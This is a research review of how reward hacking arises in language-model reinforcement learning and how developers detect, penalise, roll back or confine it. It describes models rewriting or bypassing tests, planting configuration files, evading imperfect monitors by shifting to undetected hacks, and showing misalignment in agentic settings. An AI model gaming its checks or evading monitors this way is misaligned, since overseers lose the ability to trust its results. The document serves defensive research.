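Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, repeatedly patched exploits within a single run. They built 72 simulated rule systems, such as those for airline tickets and drug patents. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote a plan for scoring well under the rules, and another language model simulated and scored the outcome. After each training iteration, the system turned every successful exploit into a written patch. The next prompt included all the patches so far, and a plan that violated any of them received no reward.

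The main experiments lasted ten iterations, but five environments were extended to 100. The best scores mostly came early, while the number of exploits kept growing, reaching 65 for airline tickets and 64 for drug patents. In the patent and credit card environments, later plans used the same mechanism, adapted to the wording of the patches. Many patches had banned a visible feature of an exploit without fixing the flaw that made it work.

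A reworded exploit could still earn reward, so these results are better evidence of weak patches than of hacks that persist without reward. A lack of signal may also have contributed, since the pass rate at the last iteration was zero in four of the five environments.

### How fast a hack fades after a repair

No published run appears to have closed a loophole after hacking had saturated and then measured how fast hacking fell. The Avalon-M1 repairs come closest, but the figure of 24 of 66 sessions comes from a single audit, so it can't show a rate of decline. OpenAI's patched internal system, where models found a new exploit within days, doesn't provide a rate either.

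In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026), models often tried to rewrite the tests early on, but these attempts mostly earned no reward and gave way to honest work within about ten steps. So a common behaviour can fade quickly when it isn't rewarded. But reinforcement learning had never strengthened these failed hacks, and the models were still producing some honest successes. A saturated hack might take much longer to fade, because recovery slows sharply as honest solutions become rarer.

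Closing the loophole during the honest phase would also have prevented the models from hacking successfully again later. A team that fixes an environment mid-run could provide the missing measurement by counting every attempt at the old exploit, including failed ones, at each step.

### Countdown-Code's penalties and warnings

Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that hacked on more than 96 percent of puzzles after fine-tuning on contaminated examples. Comparing the returned files with the originals was enough to detect a hack. The penalties cut the reward for a detected hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25, while an honest solution still earned 1 and a failure 0.

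They also tried two warnings in the prompt, without changing the reward. The milder one told the model not to modify the test and to work only on the arithmetic expression. The stricter one prohibited any trick to bypass the checks and added that an attempt would invalidate the solution.

Hacking stayed below 20 percent with every penalty and both warnings. The warnings suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did, but true reward levelled off near 0.4 with the milder warning and fell to zero with the stricter one. With the penalties, true reward recovered and kept improving, though it ended below the level reached with clean fine-tuning data.

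The penalties also reduced hacking on other programming problems. Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks fell from 0.38 to 0.15 as the penalty increased. On LeetCode problems, it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The original model's share on HumanEval was 0.03, so even the largest penalty prevented only part of the increase.

Khalifa and colleagues applied the penalties and warnings from the start of reinforcement learning, when the fine-tuned model hardly ever hacked. The measures therefore kept rare hacking from becoming common. The experiment did not test whether they could remove a hack that was already dominant.

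### How large a penalty has to be

Even the largest penalty in Countdown-Code left a hack worth more than a failure. It may have been enough because honest attempts often succeeded. If a hack always passes and the penalty is $p$, the hack earns $1-p$. An honest attempt with success rate $s$ earns $s$ on average, so honest work pays better only when

$$s > 1-p$$

With a penalty of 0.25, honest attempts earn more reward than the hack only if they succeed more than 75 percent of the time. The model trained on clean data reached about 78 percent, so even the smallest penalty could make honest attempts more rewarding by the end of a run. The hack would still have earned more on harder puzzles, which may explain some of the hacking that remained.

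A monitor's mistakes change this comparison. The programming environment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* gives 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and the standard penalty subtracts 3. If the monitor is right 90 percent of the time, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. The paper compares this with about 1.25 for an honest attempt that succeeds 35 percent of the time, after subtracting mistaken penalties.

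By the same arithmetic, honest attempts lose their advantage on harder problems. At a success rate of 20 percent, where the model started, an honest attempt earns about 0.8, the same as a hack. On a problem the model can't solve, an honest attempt earns only 0.2, so hacking still earns four times as much.

In the same team's smaller experiments from 2025, one run with a 90 percent accurate monitor ended in heavy hacking. Around step 50, a few hacks went unpenalized, and the average reward for hacks then exceeded the reward for failed honest programs. By the team's calculation, a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for hacks to −0.1, but it would also have penalized honest programs more heavily when the monitor flagged them by mistake.

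Wu and Tang's own remedy also shows the importance of putting hacks below failures. They compared the model's internal activations on pairs of sentences, one about taking an illegitimate shortcut and one not, to find a direction associated with shortcuts. During training, they reduced the reward of rollouts whose activations pointed in that direction more than the group's average. One version subtracts from the reward $r$, and the other multiplies it:

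$$r' = r - 2z \qquad\text{or}\qquad r' = r\,\big(1-2\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations the rollout is above the group's average, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which exceeds one half for any positive $z$. Take a successful hack that would earn 3.5 and has a $z$ of 1. Subtraction leaves it with 1.5, still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. Multiplication gives it about −1.6. The hacking rates differ accordingly:

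| Model | No penalty | Subtracting | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 64.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 47.8% | 15.1% |

With multiplication, Phi-4-mini also solved 12.0 percent of the test problems when it could not touch the tests, compared with 1.2 percent after unpenalised training. It is unclear how the score could distinguish between rollouts in a group, because the paper takes it from the end of the prompt, which is the same for all of them.

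A larger penalty does little to deter a hack that never triggers it. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in their scoring rules by up to 20. The first exploit came later, but the model still found most of the known loopholes. The penalties were for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, so a plan that avoided those outcomes could exploit the rules without being penalized.

Very strong penalties can also ruin a run. In the monitor experiments, 40 percent of runs degenerated into giving only incorrect answers when the penalty's weight was doubled and the penalty was made proportional to the monitor's score. *IR$^3$* (2026) proposes adjusting the penalty automatically, raising it when hacking exceeds a set ceiling and lowering it when hacking is under control.

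### Monitors that make mistakes

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalties from an imperfect monitor can favour the hacks it misses. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work.

The November 2026 experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* tested two kinds of monitor, with ten random seeds per condition. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, trained on examples of deception unrelated to the task. The other was a language model, Qwen3 235B, acting as a judge. Most runs still ended in hacking when either monitor was used as a penalty. The experiments also included simulated monitors, made by flipping correct labels at random. Even at 70 percent accuracy, these matched or outperformed the real monitors, because their errors had no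 pattern.

Using a more capable judge helped. Four judges did about equally well on a test before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge ended up solving 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for models trained with Qwen3 235B.

A probe trained on the hack itself worked better than one trained on general deception. It prevented hacking from taking over in repeats of the three runs that had supplied its training examples, and it was also highly effective with new seeds. The 2025 experiments, which trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps with three seeds, had similar results. Without intervention, those models hacked on about 79 percent of test attempts. With penalties from a probe trained on hacking responses, none of the runs learned to hack. A developer with an entrenched hack can train a detector on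 the thousands of examples the run has already produced.

The researchers then applied these lessons to two other environments. They flagged more rollouts, included easier problems, and used a more capable judge or, when the monitor was a probe, dropped flagged rollouts. In a medical chat environment that gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, hacking fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography task that rewarded detail too heavily, the model had learned to invent facts. The improved judge reduced this by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9.

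Some tasks have no test file or sandbox to repair, because a learned reward model scores the answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties during training as new hacks appear. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and produced better answers than the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the discovered hacks did not prevent hacking. Because each penalty is added only after a hack appears, training may already have reinforced the hack by then.

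### Dropping flagged rollouts

Developers also use filters in practice. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes excluding confirmed hacks from training and flagging suspicious cases for further review. A filter removes the hack's reward without training the model to avoid anything, so a mistaken flag removes only one example from training.

The 2025 experiments compared filters with penalties. With perfect labels, hacking fell to about 0 percent with penalties and 0.9 percent with filtering. With imperfect monitors of equal accuracy, filtered models solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than penalised ones, but hacking rose above 20 percent in four filtered runs and only one penalised run.

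Part of the reason is that the filter removed only full hacks. Other attempts to overwrite the tests stayed in training and became more common. A penalty gave more protection because it discouraged the hack and, to some extent, similar behaviour.

Filters are also much weaker once a hack is common. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of hacks in a batch of 256 rollouts. It will usually miss none if 1 percent of the rollouts are hacks, but about 24 if 95 percent are. Those 24 keep their full reward and outnumber the 13 rollouts that aren't hacks. Something similar happened in one of the 2025 runs, where the monitor was discarding more than half of the rollouts and the few hacks it missed gained more influence over each update.

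### Combining a repair with a penalty

If a hack is already dominant, a developer could close the loophole and penalise attempts to use it. Closing the loophole removes the reward even when the monitor misses an attempt. The penalty scores detected attempts below honest failures, so training can still discourage the hack in groups where no response succeeds. The penalty can be small because GRPO scales rewards relative to their spread within each group.

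The gain from adding a penalty is greatest when honest attempts rarely succeed. Suppose that 1 percent of rollouts are honest attempts and 5 percent of those succeed. About 0.4 percent of groups of eight rollouts would contain a signal after a repair alone, compared with about 7.7 percent with a reliable penalty for tampering.

Nobody appears to have tested this combination on an entrenched hack. The main danger is that the model learns to fail without tampering, since that would count as an improvement over tampering. The developer should therefore track honest successes as well as tampering, and reduce the penalty if tampering falls but successes don't rise. When all eight rollouts in nearly every group still attempt the hack, even the penalty provides no signal, and the developer has to add honest attempts or return to an earlier checkpoint.

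## Undoing or confining what was learned

Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes everything the model has learned since then, including the hack. Developers can also pull the model back gradually by penalising its distance from a version that does not hack. If they prepare in advance, they can confine hacking to a set of weights or a prompt that they later remove.

### Returning to a checkpoint

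Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback in February 2026, during reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared on tasks that did not. The model was also piling on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model had learned these habits. It changed the environments, then resumed training. Because Anthropic changed the environments as well and gives no rates for the habits before or after, the case does not show what a rollback achieves alone.

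When a hack spreads gradually, it is hard to identify the right checkpoint to roll back to. Onset, when half of the rollouts are hacks, comes far too late to guide the choice. In Prime Intellect's story experiments, rewarded words that started in a few percent of outputs spread to half of them in under 20 steps. If the hack still earns reward, rolling back to a point where it was uncommon delays its spread only briefly.

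Once developers know what the hack looks like, they can search the training logs for it. At 256 rollouts per step, the 12 steps before a checkpoint contain 3,072 rollouts. If none of them contains a hack, the hacking rate was probably below 0.1 percent. The search should cover every kind of tampering, successful or not.

The size of the gradient may help narrow the search. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) saw it rise when a small Qwen model began to fool the language model that judged its answers. They warn that gradient size could mislead in other settings, so the rollouts are better evidence.

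A rollback wastes the compute used since the checkpoint and discards any legitimate progress. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 200 steps, the last one without the hack may be up to 200 steps earlier than necessary. The developer should also restore the optimizer's stored averages from the same checkpoint, since the current ones still reflect updates that reinforced the hack.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint and resuming training without other changes repeats the same recipe. Qwen3-4B hacked in every repeat on hard programming problems, so a rollback alone would probably have failed there. It would also fail if the seed came from fine-tuning, because every later checkpoint would contain it. The developer would then have to go back to before the fine-tuning and clean the fine-tuning examples.

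After the rollback, Anthropic still had to work on its environments. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could check them, and in April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Some flawed environments still stayed in training too long because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

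When there isn't time to fix every loophole before training resumes, those that work on many tasks should be fixed first. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer on single-digit multiplication with a verifier that accepted some wrong answers. They compared two repairs from the same checkpoint. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed the same number of errors scattered across problems. After training, true accuracy was 98.7 percent with the first repair and 90.9 percent with the second. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap to 38 percentage points. The verifier's own reward stayed above 0.97 in all cases, so it would not have revealed the difference.

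### Pulling the policy back towards a clean reference

If the reference model hardly ever hacks, a KL penalty opposes the hack. *GARDO* (2025), a paper about diffusion models (a type often used to generate images), gives a formula for the balance between two outputs once training has reached the best trade-off between reward and penalty. For a hack and an honest solution, it is

$$\frac{\pi^*_{\text{hack}}}{\pi^*_{\text{honest}}} = \frac{\pi^{\text{ref}}_{\text{hack}}}{\pi^{\text{ref}}_{\text{honest}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{hack}}-r_{\text{honest}}}{\beta}\right)$$

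Here β is the strength of the penalty. If the hack and the honest solution earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the policy keeps the reference model's ratio of hacks to honest solutions, whether that ratio is 1 to 99 or 99 to 1.

The two-action softmax model shows how strongly the penalty pulls along the way. Let $d$ again be the amount by which the honest solution's reward exceeds the hack's. With a penalty, the policy changes as if this gap were

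$$d + \beta \ln\frac{O_{\text{policy}}}{O_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $O$ is the number of hacks per honest solution. The table gives the added term for β = 0.1:

| Reference model | Policy hacks 99.9% of the time | Policy hacks 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (hacks 1% of the time) | +1.15 | +0.46 |
| Refreshed after the hack took over (99.9%) | 0 | −0.69 |

If a developer closes the loophole, so that $d$ is 1, a clean reference initially more than doubles the pull towards honest work. A reference copied from the hacked policy has no effect at first, but it cancels more than two thirds of the reward gap by the time the policy is halfway to recovery. If the loophole is still open and both behaviours earn the same reward, the copied reference pulls the policy back to the hack whenever it moves away.

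A clean reference also helps when all eight rollouts in a group hack and fail. In GRPO's original form, the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss and does not depend on reward differences within the group, so it can make the hack less likely even when every advantage is zero.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs, the penalty for diverging from the reference can come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. To prevent this, the paper periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimizer's averages. If the policy has already learned a hack by then, the new reference contains it too.

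In Ackermann and colleagues' theoretical analysis, $i$ resets have the same effect as dividing the original penalty by $i$, provided that training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty after every reset and the reward never changes. Under these conditions, a hack that earns the same reward as an honest solution would stay as rare relative to that solution as it was at the start. Resets therefore entrench such a hack only when training has already made it more common than the formula predicts, as the rich-get-richer effect can do. Resets can also preserve the influence of an old reward after a developer has corrected it.

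Ackermann and colleagues also found that resets can help. They trained four models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Three models' win rates against reference summaries were 8 to 16 percentage points higher with resets than with a fixed reference model, and the fourth's was about the same. Weakening the penalty alone did not produce the same gain. On a second set of tasks, resets made little difference to two models and lowered the third's win rate by almost four points. The experiments did not start from an entrenched hack, so they are not evidence that resets are safe once one has formed.

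In the same team's mathematics experiments, a KL penalty that kept the model close to a clean reference protected its accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started with 37.5 percent accuracy and trained on school mathematics with a small language model as judge. Without a penalty, it learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell to 1.9 percent. Accuracy rose to 55.5 percent with the KL penalty, and to 67.8 percent when large gradients were penalised instead.

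A strong KL penalty can also block useful learning. In one of Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments, the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one of 64 problems. Because it rejected that answer on the others, training without a penalty made these errors rarer than in the starting model. Raising β to 0.3 kept them at their original rate, and true accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. Pulling a model back toward a reference helps only if the reference has a better mix of honest and dishonest answers than training would reach without the penalty.

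Before each refresh, the developer should therefore measure hacking in the proposed reference and keep the old one in case the new one hacks. If the current reference already hacks, the developer can replace it with a checkpoint from before the hack and leave the policy unchanged. This would preserve more of the later learning than a full rollback, though the penalty would also weaken some honest skills. The benefit for an entrenched hack is a prediction from the equations, not an experimental result.

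### Confining a hack to removable weights

GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), the method that *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* proposes, lets a model learn detected hacks but directs that learning into weights that the developer will delete. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the original model and add two equally small sets of new neurons to every layer. One is the "retain" adapter and the other the "forget" adapter.
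2. Generate rollouts with both adapters switched on and score them as usual. A monitor flags hacks but does not change their reward.
3. Update both adapters on unflagged rollouts. Update only the forget adapter on flagged ones, with twice the usual gradient.
4. Meanwhile, train the model with only the retain adapter switched on, ideally in a separate environment without loopholes.
5. Delete the forget adapter after training.

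The doubling keeps the overall pressure to learn a flagged hack about the same as in ordinary training. Without it, a flag would work like a mild penalty and favour the hacks that the monitor misses. The group average leaves out flagged rollouts because hacks tend to score highly, and including them would give the remaining rollouts mostly negative advantages.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the contaminated examples, then tested GRAFT on it in Countdown-Code. Their monitor caught every rollout in which the model replaced the test with one that always passed, but missed those in which it changed the puzzle or removed the check on which numbers it used. Without any intervention, the model replaced the test in most rollouts. A reward penalty stopped it from replacing the test, but it learned to remove the number check instead, in about 26 percent of rollouts. A developer relying on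 the monitor would have wrongly concluded that this model wasn't hacking.

With GRAFT, the model kept using the hack that the monitor could catch, and the undetected kinds did not spread. The researchers then tested the trained model on two other sets of programming problems:

| Problems | Hacking before reinforcement learning | With both adapters | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 4.7% | up to 38% | 1.6% |
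| HumanEval | 1.4% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| LeetCode with a loophole | 11.5% | 39.6% | 9.9% |

After the researchers deleted one of its two adapters, the model solved about 16 percentage points more Countdown puzzles than before reinforcement learning. In a control run that updated both adapters on every rollout, the model still hacked about 22 percent of the time after the same deletion. Deletion therefore works only if the model learned the hack mainly in the deleted weights.

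On the LeetCode problems, the model most often wrote the expected answers directly into its code, a hack that was not possible in Countdown-Code. Deleting the adapter removed this extra hacking too, which suggests that the adapter held a fairly general tendency to cheat. But in four variants with less familiar prompts, the adapter had added little hacking, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

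The team also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, in six simpler environments. In one, it answered questions such as what colour a banana is and earned extra reward for using words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed". With a penalty, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently, and with a filter it also favoured hacks the monitor missed. GRAFT left less hacking than any other method across the six environments, but it often reduced performance on the intended task. Without step 4, task performance fell almost to zero in two environments.

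GRAFT can also fail because it leaves the hack's reward in place. In one version of a number-sorting task, the model hacked on every prompt, so the retain adapter had no honest rollouts to learn from. In an addition task, swapping which hacks the monitor could detect left the final model hacking about 60 percent of the time. Learning the detected hacks in the forget adapter had not kept the undetected ones out of the retain adapter.

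The same approach can confine bad demonstrations during fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labelled. When a prompt told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did. The original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated about 30 percent of the time. Without the prompt, most methods led to hacking on fewer than 5 percent of tasks, so GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training seed.

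The evidence from reinforcement learning covers only single-turn tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its monitors were simple rules with fixed blind spots, whereas real monitors may be language models whose errors change during training. The team also deliberately chose environments where penalties fail, so the results do not show how often GRAFT would beat a penalty in practice.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use removable modules for dangerous knowledge rather than reward hacks. They isolate the knowledge in these modules during pretraining, so a developer can switch them on or off for different users.

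### Confining a hack to a prompt

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the hack to the training prompts and drops the request afterwards. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that this makes the model associate the hack with a context that does not occur in normal use. The experiment with GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions fits this explanation, since training on them reduced that model's hacking only when the examples kept the original system prompt.

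Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B after contaminated fine-tuning. In each training prompt, they explained that the model could pass by rewriting the checking function to return "True". Both models hacked on nearly 100 percent of attempts during training, but almost never did so after the team removed the explanation.

The Qwen2.5 model's true reward fell early in training and recovered only partly, unlike with penalties. The loss probably occurred because a model that hacks in nearly every rollout gets little practice at arithmetic.

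The GRAFT experiments support this explanation. When every Countdown puzzle had a loophole, inoculation reduced hacking without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT. When half of the puzzles had no loophole, inoculation matched GRAFT on hacking and puzzle solving. The puzzles without a loophole gave the model practice at solving puzzles honestly, even while it hacked the others.

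Inoculation can also fail to prevent related hacks. After training on Countdown puzzles that all had the loophole, the inoculated model wrote expected answers directly into 23 percent of its LeetCode solutions, compared with 8.8 percent before reinforcement learning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which inoculation only partly prevented reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It reports that text resembling the training request can trigger misbehaviour, even if the text means the opposite.

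According to the same paper, Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also rolled back part of Mythos Preview's training, so it evidently did not rely on inoculation alone.

### When each option has to be in place

| Option | What the developer needs beforehand | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A checkpoint from before the hack | All learning since that checkpoint |
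| Clean reference | A saved model that rarely hacks | Slower learning and some honest skills |
| GRAFT | Separate adapters and a monitor, before the hack is learned | Useful skills stored in the deleted adapter |
| Inoculation prompting | A request that covers the likely hack, before the hack is learned | Honest practice during training |

A developer who discovers an entrenched hack without having prepared for it can still roll back or restore a clean reference. Adding GRAFT then would not help much, because the hack is already in the main weights and would remain there after a new adapter was deleted. Starting inoculation late has a similar problem, because the model already hacks without being asked and training it to hack on request does nothing to discourage that.

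If no clean checkpoint exists, the developer can repair the environment and use the original model as the reference, though the model may lose some honest skills. If one does exist, rolling back to it makes confinement possible again. The developer can then repair the known loophole, add the adapters and resume training with a monitor that looks for similar hacks. If demonstrations seeded the hack, the adapters must be in place from the start of fine-tuning, or the hack will again be in the weights that remain.

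## Testing whether the hack is gone

Every intervention described so far can bring a model's hacking rate close to zero, but a low rate does not prove that the hack is gone. Developers usually measure the rate in the repaired environment, with ordinary prompts, soon after the repair. The hack may return when a loophole reopens, when training continues or when the prompt changes, as it did in Khalifa and colleagues' inoculated models.

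A low hacking rate can also be temporary. The models that Wu and Tang trained went back to rewriting tests after only about 15 honest steps. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a similar return in several long runs. After a model had learned to hack, its reward fell to almost zero, and with further training it learned to hack again, more robustly than before. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who ran the experiments, have no explanation for this. A developer who measured only the hacking rate during the collapse would have thought the problem was solved, although honest successes had disappeared too. Low rates sometimes last, as in the extended runs on easy problems in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

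### Knowledge that outlasts the behaviour

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested a model before, during and after a period of hacking to measure what it had learned about its grader's flaws. They call what the model learned PRIME, which is unrelated to the drone study of the same name. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with a grader that had three flaws. A program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, by ending the test process early with a success code, or by adding a configuration file that changes the reported results.

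At each checkpoint, the model received the same set of programs that passed the grader but failed the task. It answered three questions about each program: whether it solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of programs for which all three answers scored at least 4.

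The probe therefore measures how well the model understands hacks it is shown, not how often it writes them. The scoring rules for the first question also reward a clear, well-argued assessment without requiring it to be correct.

Even so, the probe score predicted hacking. It passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before the hacking rate reached a sustained 25 percent. Among checkpoints that hacked on fewer than 5 percent of attempts when measured, those with high probe scores hacked on 37 percent of attempts 20 steps later, compared with 5 percent for those with low scores.

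At about step 180, when the model hacked on 40 percent of its attempts, Beigi and colleagues copied it and trained the copies with different rewards. In the copy trained with the true reward, the hacking rate fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but the probe score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed grader, and hacking returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run.

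This comes close to measuring how fast an established hack fades once it stops earning reward, which has not been measured directly. Hacking probably declined quickly because it had not yet saturated. It eventually reached about 65 percent in the original run, so at 40 percent the model was still producing many honest solutions that the true reward could reinforce.

The comparison of 22 steps with 164 is harder to interpret because the original run started from a model with no reinforcement learning on these problems, while the relapsing copy had already had about 260 steps. A matched control would have trained for 260 steps on the true reward before its first exposure to the flawed grader.

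A high probe score after a repair doesn't by itself mean the repair failed, since a good code reviewer needs the same knowledge. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest final probe score of the models compared, 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size. In another copy of the main model, random rewards brought the probe score back towards its early level of about 0.15. The relapse test measured only the true reward, so it doesn't show whether a lower probe score would have slowed the relapse.

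Beigi and colleagues trained three further copies with two of the grader's flaws closed and the third left open. After 60 steps, these copies hacked on 49 to 61 percent of attempts, and 85 to 91 percent of the hacks used the remaining flaw. Their answers to probe questions about that flaw improved 12 to 17 steps before they began to exploit it more. The flaw had been available all along, so these copies did not have to discover a new one. They were also separate from the copy trained on the true reward, which relapsed under the original grader with all three flaws.

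### Passing in chat and failing as an agent

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to hack. The models learned about the exploits either from a description in the system prompt or from training on synthetic documents mixed with ordinary pretraining text. They then went through reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Those that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated tests, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment.

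Anthropic then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this brought misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70 percent of the earlier effect remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks. The figure covers misaligned behaviour in general, so it does not measure how much reward hacking remained. Still, a developer who had tested only in chat would have wrongly concluded that the safety training had worked everywhere.

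Dubiński and colleagues found that even the format of a prompt can affect how often a model gives misaligned answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent harmless chat, then asked it general questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time. When a system prompt instructed it to write its answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 25 percent.

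One experiment tested a repair by training a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chats. Misalignment fell almost to zero on ordinary questions and to 0.41 percent with the Python format, so the later training removed most of the effect but not all. This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may leave weaker or stronger associations with the training format.

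Golechha and colleagues repeated Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiments on four open models: OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS at 20 and 120 billion. When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack in most runs. When knowledge of the exploits came from about 70,000 synthetic documents instead, both OLMo models learned to hack with both random seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did.

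Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the hacking with four models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. In their runs, prompts that prohibited hacking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it.

The spread to other misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the runs with synthetic documents, the OLMo models' average misalignment over six tests ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 percent. Most of the increase came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. The smaller model's increase was not clearly significant, because a control trained with the exploits disabled also became somewhat more misaligned. In two of the four models, the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model.

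Golechha and colleagues' work supports the finding that models readily learn these hacks. However, they report no chat-like safety training, so their work does not test whether agentic misbehaviour persists after such training.

They also added various sentences to the system prompt at test time. In one hacking model, sentences about being evaluated reduced misalignment more than instructions to behave well did. The effect was small and they tested only two models, but the result is a reason to make test prompts look like ordinary work.

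### What one hack does to the rest of a conversation

A model can also hack more because of what is in its conversation, with no change to its weights. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in text games and used software to record each time a model exploited one. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier games. A file elsewhere on the computer contained the secret word. Three models, each with 20 conversations, often took several games to find the file, but once they had hacked, they almost always hacked again. Two other models never hacked in this setup.

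The experiment does not show that the first hack made later ones more likely, although Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive". Suppose a model finds the file at the start of half its conversations and uses it in nine out of ten games in those conversations. It would hack in 45 percent of all games but in 90 percent of games after a first hack, because a first hack happens only in conversations where it found the file. In one recorded case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used information it had already found, noting that a decrypted file had helped in the previous game and checking whether the same approach would work again.

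Hu and colleagues tested the effect of context directly by showing 14 models, none of which they had trained to hack, up to ten programs that a hacking model had written for other tasks. After ten examples of the configuration-file exploit, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 85 percent of its programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17 percent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. Examples from comparison models that had only read the documents, or only had the reinforcement learning, led to almost no hacks, so the hacked programs in the context caused the copying.

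Some models did not follow the hacked examples at first but did after a failed attempt. When GPT-5.5's first program failed, Hu and colleagues showed it the error report and let it revise its code. With ten hacked examples in the context, it hacked in about 25 percent of these cases. A test that records only the first attempt would have missed these hacks.

A developer can separate the two effects by first measuring how often the repaired model hacks in new conversations, with no saved notes or earlier code. Hacks in these conversations come from the weights and the task prompt. The developer can then add the same record of an earlier hack to conversations with the repaired model and with a model that never learned the hack. If hacking rises equally in both models, the context is enough to explain the increase. If it rises much more in the repaired model, the weights have probably kept a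 tendency that the record brings out.

### Four tests without further training

The never-hacked model should start from the same checkpoint and train for the same number of steps, with the loophole closed throughout. If the seed was in the fine-tuning data, the never-hacked model also needs fine-tuning on a clean version of that data.

The developer reopens the old loophole in a copy of the environment and uses the original training prompts, without mentioning a test. Some of the problems should be hard, since Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more as games became harder. The model should also get a chance to revise its work after failing.

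Hu and colleagues count a program as a hack only if it contains a known exploit, passes the flawed grader and fails a sound one. This definition is useful for measuring successful cheating, but after a repair the developer should also count failed attempts, because they show that the model still tries to use the exploit.

Tests should include unfamiliar loopholes, because a model may have learned to avoid one exploit and still take others. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, for example, the policy exploited mostly different flaws after the reward model was retrained.

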